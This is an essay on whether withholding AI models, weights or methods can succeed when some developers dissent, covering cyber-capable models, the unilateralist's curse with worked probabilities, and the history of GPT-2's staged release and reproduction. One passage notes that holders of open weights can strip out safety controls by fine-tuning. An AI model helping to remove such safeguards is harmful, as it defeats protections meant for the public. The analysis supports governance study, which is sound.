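# Whether the Spread of AI Tools Can Be Suppressed When Some Developers Disagree

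## What is being restricted, and what would count as success

AI developers sometimes hold back a model, method or code because they expect its release to do harm, while other developers with similar skills disagree and publish. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build working attacks on software flaws without human help, and gave access only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has comparable abilities, and two weeks later let anyone download it.

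How comparable the two models are depends on who measures them, and against what. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the company's control. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's test results on ExploitBench. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says this benchmark measures how well a model turns a given vulnerability into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

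Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of a rival's product, but Z.ai's own figures also put its model near the front. In a wire report of August 2026, Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym) and well behind at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). Nobody had independently verified these results. The 54.4% is also so far above 50 in 410 that the two companies must have run or scored ExploitBench differently. The figures suggest that Z.ai had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, but not with its successor.

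### What a developer can release

Releasing a tool means making some part of it available to people outside the developer. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, names data, algorithms and compute (the processing power that trains and runs a model) as the three ingredients of a capable model. Training combines them into weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Most kinds of release share all or part of one ingredient, but publishing the weights shares the trained model itself.

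| What the developer releases | What it gives someone who wants to rebuild the tool | What it gives someone who wants to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea, or the news that it works | A reason to try, and some assurance that the effort can pay off | Nothing usable |
| A paper | The method in outline, with steps missing | Little, without skilled staff and compute |
| Training details (settings, order of stages, what failed) | Fewer wasted training runs | Little directly |
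| Code | A working version of the algorithm | A ready tool if the program runs alone; little if it needs trained weights |
| Data | An ingredient that can be slow and costly to collect | Direct use, where the data are themselves dangerous or private |
| Weights | A trained model to alter or to train further | Unsupervised use for as long as the copy lasts |
| Hosted access (use through the developer's or a cloud company's servers) | Outputs to study, or to train another model on | Use within the limits that the host enforces |

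Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. They call models released without these "open-weight" and think "open-source" often overstates how much the developer has shared. But a person who wants to use a model for harm doesn't need to reproduce it. A developer that publishes the weights and keeps the data secret has stopped competitors from reproducing the model but has still given everyone the means to misuse it.

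The value of each part also depends on what is already public. Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model for particular work. Post-training more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploitation, and Z.ai wrote that this ability grew faster than the company had expected. GLM-5.2 was already available for download. For anyone with a capable public model and enough compute, a description of post-training may be more useful than a paper on the whole design.

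### Why a developer can withdraw hosted access and cannot withdraw weights

The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore screen requests, close an account, change the model for every user at once or switch it off. When Anthropic redeployed its hosted model Claude Fable 5, it added a new classifier, a program that screens for misuse, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. Withdrawing a hosted model still does not erase the answers that users have already saved.

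Published weights are a file, and each copy works without the original. Deleting the original therefore doesn't stop people who hold copies from running them or sharing more. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users of open-weight models can also strip out safety controls, retrain the model for a specific task and run it without a commercial provider, which might otherwise notice what they were doing. This retraining, called fine-tuning, costs much less than the original training.

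A licence does not restore the lost control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence with no such restriction.

### The range between full publication and secrecy

Whittlestone and Ovadya published *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) while researchers were arguing over OpenAI's decision not to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 immediately. They divide any release into content (what the developer shares), timing (when) and distribution (with whom). A developer can restrict each one separately, for example by publishing a paper without the code, publishing everything a year late, or giving the complete model to only twenty laboratories. Staged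 release, in which smaller or weaker versions come out before the full one, combines content with timing.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also observed that complete openness had never been the usual practice. Few laboratories always published systems that others could run, and many left out the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. The debate in 2019 was about whether risk of misuse should be another reason to withhold work. They thought the choice of option mattered less than the arrangements around it: when each option applies, how that is decided, who takes part in the decision, and who manages and pays for the system. Biology and computer security already had such arrangements. Specialist bodies classify microorganisms by risk, and established procedures govern who learns of a software flaw before the public does.

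Özcan and colleagues propose intermediate tiers of openness for current models, with each model opened in proportion to its demonstrated safety. In a verified-access programme, only credentialed researchers may download the weights, much as the UK Biobank admits approved users to its medical data. In a sandbox, researchers work with a model without ever holding its weights. They concede that some future models may not be safe at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

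Developers in 2026 fall at several points on this range. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register before using the models most capable of attack. In the terms of 2019, Z.ai restricted timing and the American companies restrict distribution. Anthropic also varies content, offering Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and the same model without its cybersecurity safeguards, as Mythos 5, to vetted organisations. A dissenting developer, one that can release a tool and rejects the restriction others accept, may still accept some restraint. Z.ai itself warned of GLM-5.3's ability to exploit flaws when it announced the two-week hold, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

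### Prevention, delay and the number of users

Restraint can aim at three results, and the same episode can count as a failure by one and a partial success by another.

**Prevention** means that nobody outside the restrained group obtains an equivalent tool, so a single public release ends it. It also has to hold against a growing number of capable developers, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average. At that rate, a training run that needs 100 units of compute today would need about 14 in two years. The estimate ranges from 5.3 to 13 months, which puts the two-year figure between about 4 and 28 units, but even the slowest rate would let many more developers build the tool.

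**Delay** is the time that restraint adds before the tool becomes public:

delay = the date on which a dissenting developer releases − the date on which the restrained developer would have released

Suppose Developer A demonstrates a new capability to a few testers on 1 January 2027. It had planned to publish the weights on 1 March, but decides to withhold them. Developer B publishes the weights of a similar model on 1 July. The delay is four months, from 1 March to 1 July. If B had published on 1 February, the delay would be negative and A's restraint would have gained no time.

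Delay differs from lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight model. In the example, the lag is six months, from 1 January to 1 July. It would still be six months if A sold only hosted access and had never intended to publish weights, but A's caution would then not have delayed the public release of weights. Lag is much easier to observe than delay. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and to one from November 2025 in a second comparison, a lag of four to seven months. Some of that gap would exist even if no developer withheld anything, because followers need time to catch up.

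The second date is hard to determine in the Mythos case. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released the weights of its model at the end of August. If Anthropic would otherwise have opened Mythos Preview to all its customers in April, the public went without such a tool for between four and five months. But those customers would have had only hosted access, which Anthropic could cut off, rather than the weights. A fair calculation has to compare the same kind of access, and for weights there may be no date to subtract, since Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models.

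The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought even a temporary restriction could make a substantial difference if it left time to build defences. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is evidence that defenders used the time, although vulnerabilities still need to be fixed after they are found.

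**The number of users** can be restricted to different degrees. According to the 2026 news report *Anthropic opens most powerful AI model to public with safeguards*, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos by early June. When a model's weights are published, access is no longer limited to a list of organisations, but not everyone can run the model. GLM-5.3's weights consist of 320 billion numbers, called parameters, which is too many for an ordinary home computer. Whittlestone and Ovadya write that how widely a harmful capability is used also depends on whether malicious actors know of it, what skills and resources they need to deploy it, and whether the results justify the effort of continuing.

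Some of these barriers are now low. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in the Chrome browser. The model combined the flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of machine work, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Specialists ran the test, so the price does not show what a novice could manage. A count of users also does not distinguish hospitals from criminal groups.

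### Disagreement over facts, values and interests

Which of these results is within reach depends partly on why the dissenting developer dissents.

Some developers dispute the facts about risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about how much harm a release or a restriction would do, whether restriction works when another group is likely to release anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, some critics accused it of exaggerating the threat to attract attention, but companies that tested the model later endorsed its capabilities. Evidence can change minds in such a dispute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which he took as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. The remedy is better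 shared evidence. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend threat modelling, which means working out with outside specialists who would attack what and how, and an equally serious study of the harm that secrecy does. Tests by a body that both sides trust also provide shared evidence.

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about restriction because their values differ. Someone who considers open research a fundamental good, for example, may reject any restriction on principle. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, includes one principle that calls for restricting access where misuse is likely and endangers public safety, while another calls for keeping AI research open to all. Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2, quoted by SemiAnalysis, promised "technical access without borders", though this may be advertising as much as conviction. More test results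 will not settle conflicts over values. Whittlestone and Ovadya instead propose ethical analysis and decision procedures that people outside the leading laboratories can regard as legitimate, since a common objection to restriction is that it concentrates power in a few wealthy groups and nations. They suspect that pure conflicts of value are rarer than they seem, because most people who value openness do so for what they believe it achieves.

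Other developers have an interest in release. Özcan and colleagues describe companies that give away a model to attract outside developers or raise demand for their other products, and they connect the French company Mistral's commitment to open weights with France's aim of sovereignty in AI. Self-interest can also favour restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. A developer with enough to gain from release may accept every claim about the danger, share the values of those who hold back, and still publish. Persuasion is unlikely to change that decision. Changing the developer's incentives is more likely to work, through legal penalties, lost customers, restricted access to chips or a bargain between governments.

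The motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Z.ai warned that its model was dangerous, tested it for two weeks and published it. It could have done so because it believed two weeks of testing was enough, because it was committed to open access, or because it wanted the customers and standing that come with the strongest public model. Further safety tests might change its next decision in the first case, but probably not in the other two.

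## How one developer can undo the restraint of many

Even if every developer able to build a harmful tool wanted what was best for the public, and most judged correctly that nobody should release it, at least one would probably release it anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take an action alone, the person who thinks most highly of it decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but the country still had almost no wild rabbits. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

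Decisions about open-weight models have the same structure. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision rests solely on each developer's judgment.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues adapted their model from a problem in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and so pays too much. In their version, N agents each consider the same action, such as publishing a model's weights.

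Nobody knows the action's true value to the common good, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error d, independent of the other agents' errors. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that nobody should act. An agent acts wrongly if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means d must be greater than −V*. The probability of that is

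p = 1 − F(−V*)

An agent refrains with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved that the probability (P) that at least one developer acts approaches 1 as the number of developers (N) grows, unless errors in judgment have an upper limit and the action is so bad that even the largest possible error would not make it look good.

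If agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each agent alone acts wrongly only when its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The table applies the formula to this case and to a milder and a worse harm.

| Number of developers | Chance of release if V* = −0.5 | Chance of release if V* = −1 | Chance of release if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
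| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% with four agents when V* is −1. It is actually just under 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five.

The size of the harm matters as much as the number of developers. The curse is strongest when the harm is small compared with the developers' uncertainty about it, because an ordinary misjudgement can then make release look worthwhile. A plainly disastrous tool is less likely to be released, but at least one of twenty developers would still release a tool with a value of −2 more than a third of the time.

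If a release would be beneficial (V* = +1), however, the public loses the benefit only if every developer wrongly holds back. With five developers, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

This can happen even if no developer is selfish or biased. In the model, each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the average of many estimates would be close to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which rises as the group grows. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value with five developers and about 1.9 with twenty.

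### Persuading most developers but not all

Suppose twenty developers could release a tool with a value of −1, and a campaign persuades ten of them, chosen at random, never to release it. The chance of release falls only from 96.8% to 82.2%. Persuading fifteen lowers it to 57.8%, and persuading nineteen still leaves it at 15.9%. Most of the reduction comes from the last few developers to agree.

Real campaigns probably do worse than random persuasion, because the developers who sign a pledge most readily are those who already think release would be harmful. On average, about three of the twenty overestimate the tool's value enough to publish it. If the other seventeen sign and those three refuse, the pledge changes nothing, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of whether restraint will hold.

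Improving each developer's judgment can achieve as much as reducing their number. The newsletter essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example with ten advocacy groups, each of which misjudges a difficult question 10% of the time. All ten avoid the mistake in about 35% of cases. If internal and external criticism of each group's reasoning cut its error rate to 3%, all ten would avoid the mistake in about 74% of cases. At the original error rate, the number of groups would have to fall to three for about the same result.

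### Why a reflective developer would demand stronger evidence

A developer's decision to release a tool makes a difference only if no other developer releases it, because otherwise the tool comes out anyway. The developer should therefore ask whether it would still think the release worthwhile if it knew that all the others had considered it and declined. Their refusal would be evidence that the developer had overestimated the value of the release.

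Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far such developers should raise their threshold for acting. They assume that the true values of possible actions follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, that errors in the agents' estimates have the same spread, and that every agent knows how many others there are and follows the same rule. A single agent should then act on any estimate above 0. Two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

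With four developers and a true value of −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance of release from 49.9% to 8.8%, because an error now has to exceed 2 before anyone publishes. The higher threshold also prevents some good releases. If the true value is +1, the chance that all four wrongly hold back rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this point further. The writer accepts the original mathematics but argues that the curse affects only agents who ignore what the others' silence implies, though people often present it as affecting any group of well-meaning agents. In the post's model, each agent has a favourable or unfavourable impression of publishing, and a typical impression is right 75% of the time. If fifteen agents follow only their own impressions, at least one publishes a harmful paper in 98.7%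 of cases.

Reflective agents cannot settle on always staying silent either. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, the others' silence is no longer evidence, and each agent again has reason to trust its own impression. In the stable solution, an agent with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time in this example. The post's formulas then give a chance of about 43% that somebody publishes a harmful paper, and about 18% that nobody publishes a beneficial one. Reflection helps a great deal, but much less than a simple majority vote, which would approve the harmful paper in fewer than 2% of cases.

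Developers probably don't reason this way. Bostrom and colleagues note that people only approximate ideal reasoners, and that the value of a real action is seldom a single number that can be compared with a threshold. The forum post cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bidding in federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse rather well. But developers have less reason to learn caution, because a firm that overbids loses its own money, while the harm a developer underestimates when releasing a tool falls mostly on other people.

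### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for these situations called the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good who could take or block an action alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often or too rarely. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

Developers can share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may end the disagreement, but the people involved may not know who the others are, and many disagreements remain after a full exchange of facts. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a developer may have to reveal a training method to prove that it is harmful.

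The second is the higher threshold. It needs no communication, but each developer has to estimate how many others could act.

The third is to defer to a group decision while continuing to disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the chance of a wrong release falls to 15.9%, the same as for a single judge, however many others there are. A majority vote does better. With five developers and a value of −1, a majority wrongly approves the release 3.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% when each decides alone. Requiring unanimous approval would cause the opposite error, because the most pessimistic developer would decide. Five developers who each held a veto would block a beneficial release, with a value of +1, 57.8% of the time.

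When developers cannot hold a vote, a developer can imagine one and publish only if it thinks most of the others would approve. It can also defer to existing laws and customs. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. But national laws do not solve an international problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country decides for itself, the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

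It is also unclear who should vote. If only developers able to build the tool vote, this excludes organisations that never acquired the ability because they thought the tool too dangerous, so the voters favour release more than the field as a whole does. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision affects, or everyone competent to judge it, and leave the question open. But outsiders may not be able to judge a dangerous method without learning what it is.

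No version of the principle binds a developer that rejects it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations deciding whether to alter the climate, where four agree to accept a majority vote and the fifth will go ahead whatever the result. If four of five developers accept a vote on a tool with a value of −1 but the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance of release rises from 3.1% to about 17%. This is still far below the 57.8% chance when all five follow their own estimates, so agreement among four developers is worth having. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer, and the other four cannot reduce that risk by being more careful.

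### What changes when the assumptions do not hold

The model's least realistic assumption is that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all their errors were identical, the chance of release with twenty developers would be 15.9%, the same as with one.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study groups whose members' errors are partly shared, including groups in which one approval is enough to go ahead. Under their formula, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that at least one of twenty developers releases the tool from 96.8% to about 65%. They also measured how often different language models make the same mistakes when checking facts, code and mathematics.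 For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was close to 0.6. This shows that models from separate developers can share many of their errors when acting as judges, but the questions had known answers, so the results don't show how closely the judgments of AI companies agree.

Majority voting is also less effective when voters share errors. If their errors were independent, a vote with enough voters would almost never approve a harmful release. But when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, Li and Hai's formula for an unlimited number of voters gives a 7.9% chance of approval, because sometimes most of the voters are wrong for the same reason.

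Developers also differ in ability and in how much risk they accept. According to the essay on digital minds, meaning AI systems that may deserve moral concern, less reliable and less cautious groups will act alone more often and are also likely to carry out the action badly. With AI, this could mean a release with weaker testing and fewer safeguards. One careless developer can add more risk than many careful ones combined. If nineteen developers each have a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a tool, the chance that at least one does is about 17%. Adding a twentieth with a 50% chance raises it to about 59%.

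The model assumes that all developers want the same result and disagree only about how to reach it, which is not true of a developer that publishes for profit. The formula still works if p is the chance that a developer releases for any reason, but the argument for deferring to the group is much weaker. Bargaining may still help, since, as the digital-minds essay suggests, a group can offer a likely dissenter something it wants in return for holding back.

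### How restraint can buy time

The model covers only whether somebody releases a tool, not how long that takes, and with enough developers somebody nearly always does. To estimate the wait, suppose each developer independently has a constant release rate of 0.1 a year, a figure invented for easy arithmetic and not taken from any study. Independent rates add up, and the average wait for the first release is 1 divided by the total, so it is ten years with one developer and one year with ten. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this standard result to model how people obtain substitutes for a withheld AI model.

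| Developers still willing to release | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance of release within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 6 months | 86% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 10% |

Persuading fifteen of the twenty developers therefore delays the tool by eighteen months on average, but preventing it requires persuading all twenty. Each developer that agrees adds more delay than the one before. The first adds about ten days, and the nineteenth adds five years.

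Real rates would not stay constant or independent. Cheaper training brings in new developers, which shortens the wait, and Commey notes that the calculation leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. A war or a rival's breakthrough could likewise change several AI developers' minds at once.

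Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. In Commey's opening example, which uses numbers chosen for illustration rather than measured, skilled attackers find a substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. If attackers do find substitutes faster, withholding gives them a period in which they have the capability and many defenders do not. This does not by itself make release the better choice, because release also gives the tool to less skilled attackers who might otherwise never have obtained it.

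### Objections to the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, society gains from letting entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless, even though most new businesses fail. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

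In his drug example, the researcher's optimism does little harm because other people can stop the drug in trials before patients take it. But open weights reach users without such trials, and the developer cannot recall them. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder for reversible actions, and offering hosted access is one.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder objection themselves when they admit it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have made the world better. Much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied most of their contemporaries. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues found it embarrassing that the principle seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published version drops Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg,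 who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so.

They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget those that did harm. They add that a wider vote might have favoured Ellsberg, since many people outside the government would have wanted to see the papers. And if earlier societies were much too deferential, the curse may have helped by pushing the other way, but that would be no reason to keep it in a field that now rewards independence and being first, as they think science does.

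The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, also published on LessWrong, rejects the last reply. Its writer argues that loyalty, fear of punishment, lost funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The writer thinks people who want to stop an action should argue from its specific harms.

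Commenters on the essay answered that some modern technologies can do irreversible damage across the world, so a good historical record is weak evidence about them. Another commenter noted that cases like Galileo's and Ellsberg's do not fit the model, which assumes that people are independently estimating the same common good, because the opposing sides in those cases had different goals. Yet another suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." They would still form and defend unpopular views, which groups need in order to notice their mistakes, but would seek wider agreement before doing anything with serious consequences.

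The two sides are closer on AI than they seem. The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where it accepts that caution is necessary, but claims that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of the danger there. Developers often disagree about whether a particular AI model belongs in that exception. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine also believed they were serving the public when they published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

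The working paper by Bostrom and colleagues also raises the objection that conformity makes powerful groups better at coordinating. Their example is a criminal cartel that would collapse if any of its bosses left, so the public is better off if each boss acts on his own judgment. Similarly, a small group of leading AI companies that agreed to withhold their best models would gain power over everyone without access, and a dissenting developer might see breaking that agreement as a public service. A wider vote would partly answer this objection, but the companies would have to accept a decision they did not control.

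## How withheld models get reproduced, and how long it takes

The best-documented attempt to withhold an AI model worked for a little over six months. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but kept the full version to itself. On 22 August, two graduate students published the weights of a model almost as good. Several other groups had built similar models in the meantime but chosen not to publish them.

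### What OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Google's earlier model BERT, and could turn a short prompt into several paragraphs of mostly coherent prose. In one of OpenAI's examples, it continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns as a news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz.

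With the announcement, OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

OpenAI's staff also wanted to set an example by withholding GPT-2. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane held 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, about GPT-2 and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work. A senior OpenAI employee told him that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". The employee expected publication norms to matter a great deal within about five years and thought the field had to start changing them early. A Google blog post of January 2019 added to the urgency. The post listed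 writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and OpenAI's staff did not expect Google to take any unusual precautions over release.

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would publish larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups worked with the unreleased model under contract, on subjects such as terrorist propaganda and the detection of machine-written text.

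### The groups that reproduced GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The table lists eight groups that trained similar models before OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2.

| Group | When it announced its model | What it did with its largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, an AI company | May 2019 | Waited for OpenAI |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover, a model for writing fake news) | May | Gave them to researchers who asked, and published them in September |
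| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | June | Announced that he would publish, then decided not to |
| Facebook and Harvard University | June | Did not publish |
| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | By August | Published only a small version |
| Nvidia, the chip maker | August | Published the training code but not the weights |
| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | August | Published |
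| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | Published |

Gokaslan and Cohen were computer science students with no experience of language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they first rebuilt the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. The students took links with more than three votes from a public archive of Reddit and extracted the text from the linked pages. They kept the English pages, removed near-duplicates and very short documents, and left out Wikipedia because common tests draw on it.

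They adapted Grover's training code and kept its settings almost unchanged. OpenAI had withheld its own training code, but the Grover team had published theirs, withholding only the weights of its largest model. The finished model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most standard datasets. Shevlane places it slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the half-size version.

One training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google gave the students the computing time. According to Shevlane, the whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing time. The students trained ten slightly different versions, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought somebody willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

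Google had a commercial reason to help teams train models like GPT-2. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's chips were for a time by far the easiest way to train a model of that size, and that papers relying on them served as advertising. The Grover and Salesforce teams also used Google's cloud, and Leahy had nearly given up when Google offered him a larger system. After Leahy's announcement attracted wide attention, the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly. A supplier of compute can therefore undermine a restriction without releasing anything itself.

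Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, and that since two students had reproduced it, many other people could too. They also thought that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, which is one form of the argument that openness helps defenders. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen agreed that the work was too easy to copy for staged release to have achieved much, but thought staged release might set a useful precedent.

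When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI maintained that it was completing its original plan, but the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

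Because there is no known misuse, it is hard to tell whether the six-month delay prevented some harm or the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Why most of the groups held back

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model. Researchers at the time normally published their weights with their papers, so most of this delay can be attributed to OpenAI's decision.

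The groups that held back did not all agree that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 thought OpenAI overestimated the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed OpenAI's work, and that Hugging Face expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. According to the senior OpenAI employee, Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

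In 2020 Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of larger language models. Shevlane attributes this to concern about risk, but he could not interview those teams.

Leahy spent about 200 hours and $43,000 worth of Google's computing time on his copy. In June he wrote that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. The next day, OpenAI's policy director described to him how propagandists might use the model, which moved him somewhat but did not convince him. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that later models might, and that the field needed the habit of letting a cautious developer take its time. Leahy immediately decided not to publish it. His model later proved much weaker than GPT-2, so its release might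 not have mattered much.

OpenAI could only persuade people it knew about. Gokaslan and Cohen emailed the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions but received no reply, and they never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy staff. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, but not OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation about unreleased work.

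Shevlane thinks the structure of the field makes a coordinated delay difficult. One large conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of them came only from universities. Companies review papers before publication and can block them, but universities have little power to block theirs. Progress also comes in small steps, so most of the techniques behind a new model are already public. Researchers gain from publishing on a fashionable subject, and a claim that a model is dangerous gives them another question to write about.

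### GPT-3 and the effect of cost

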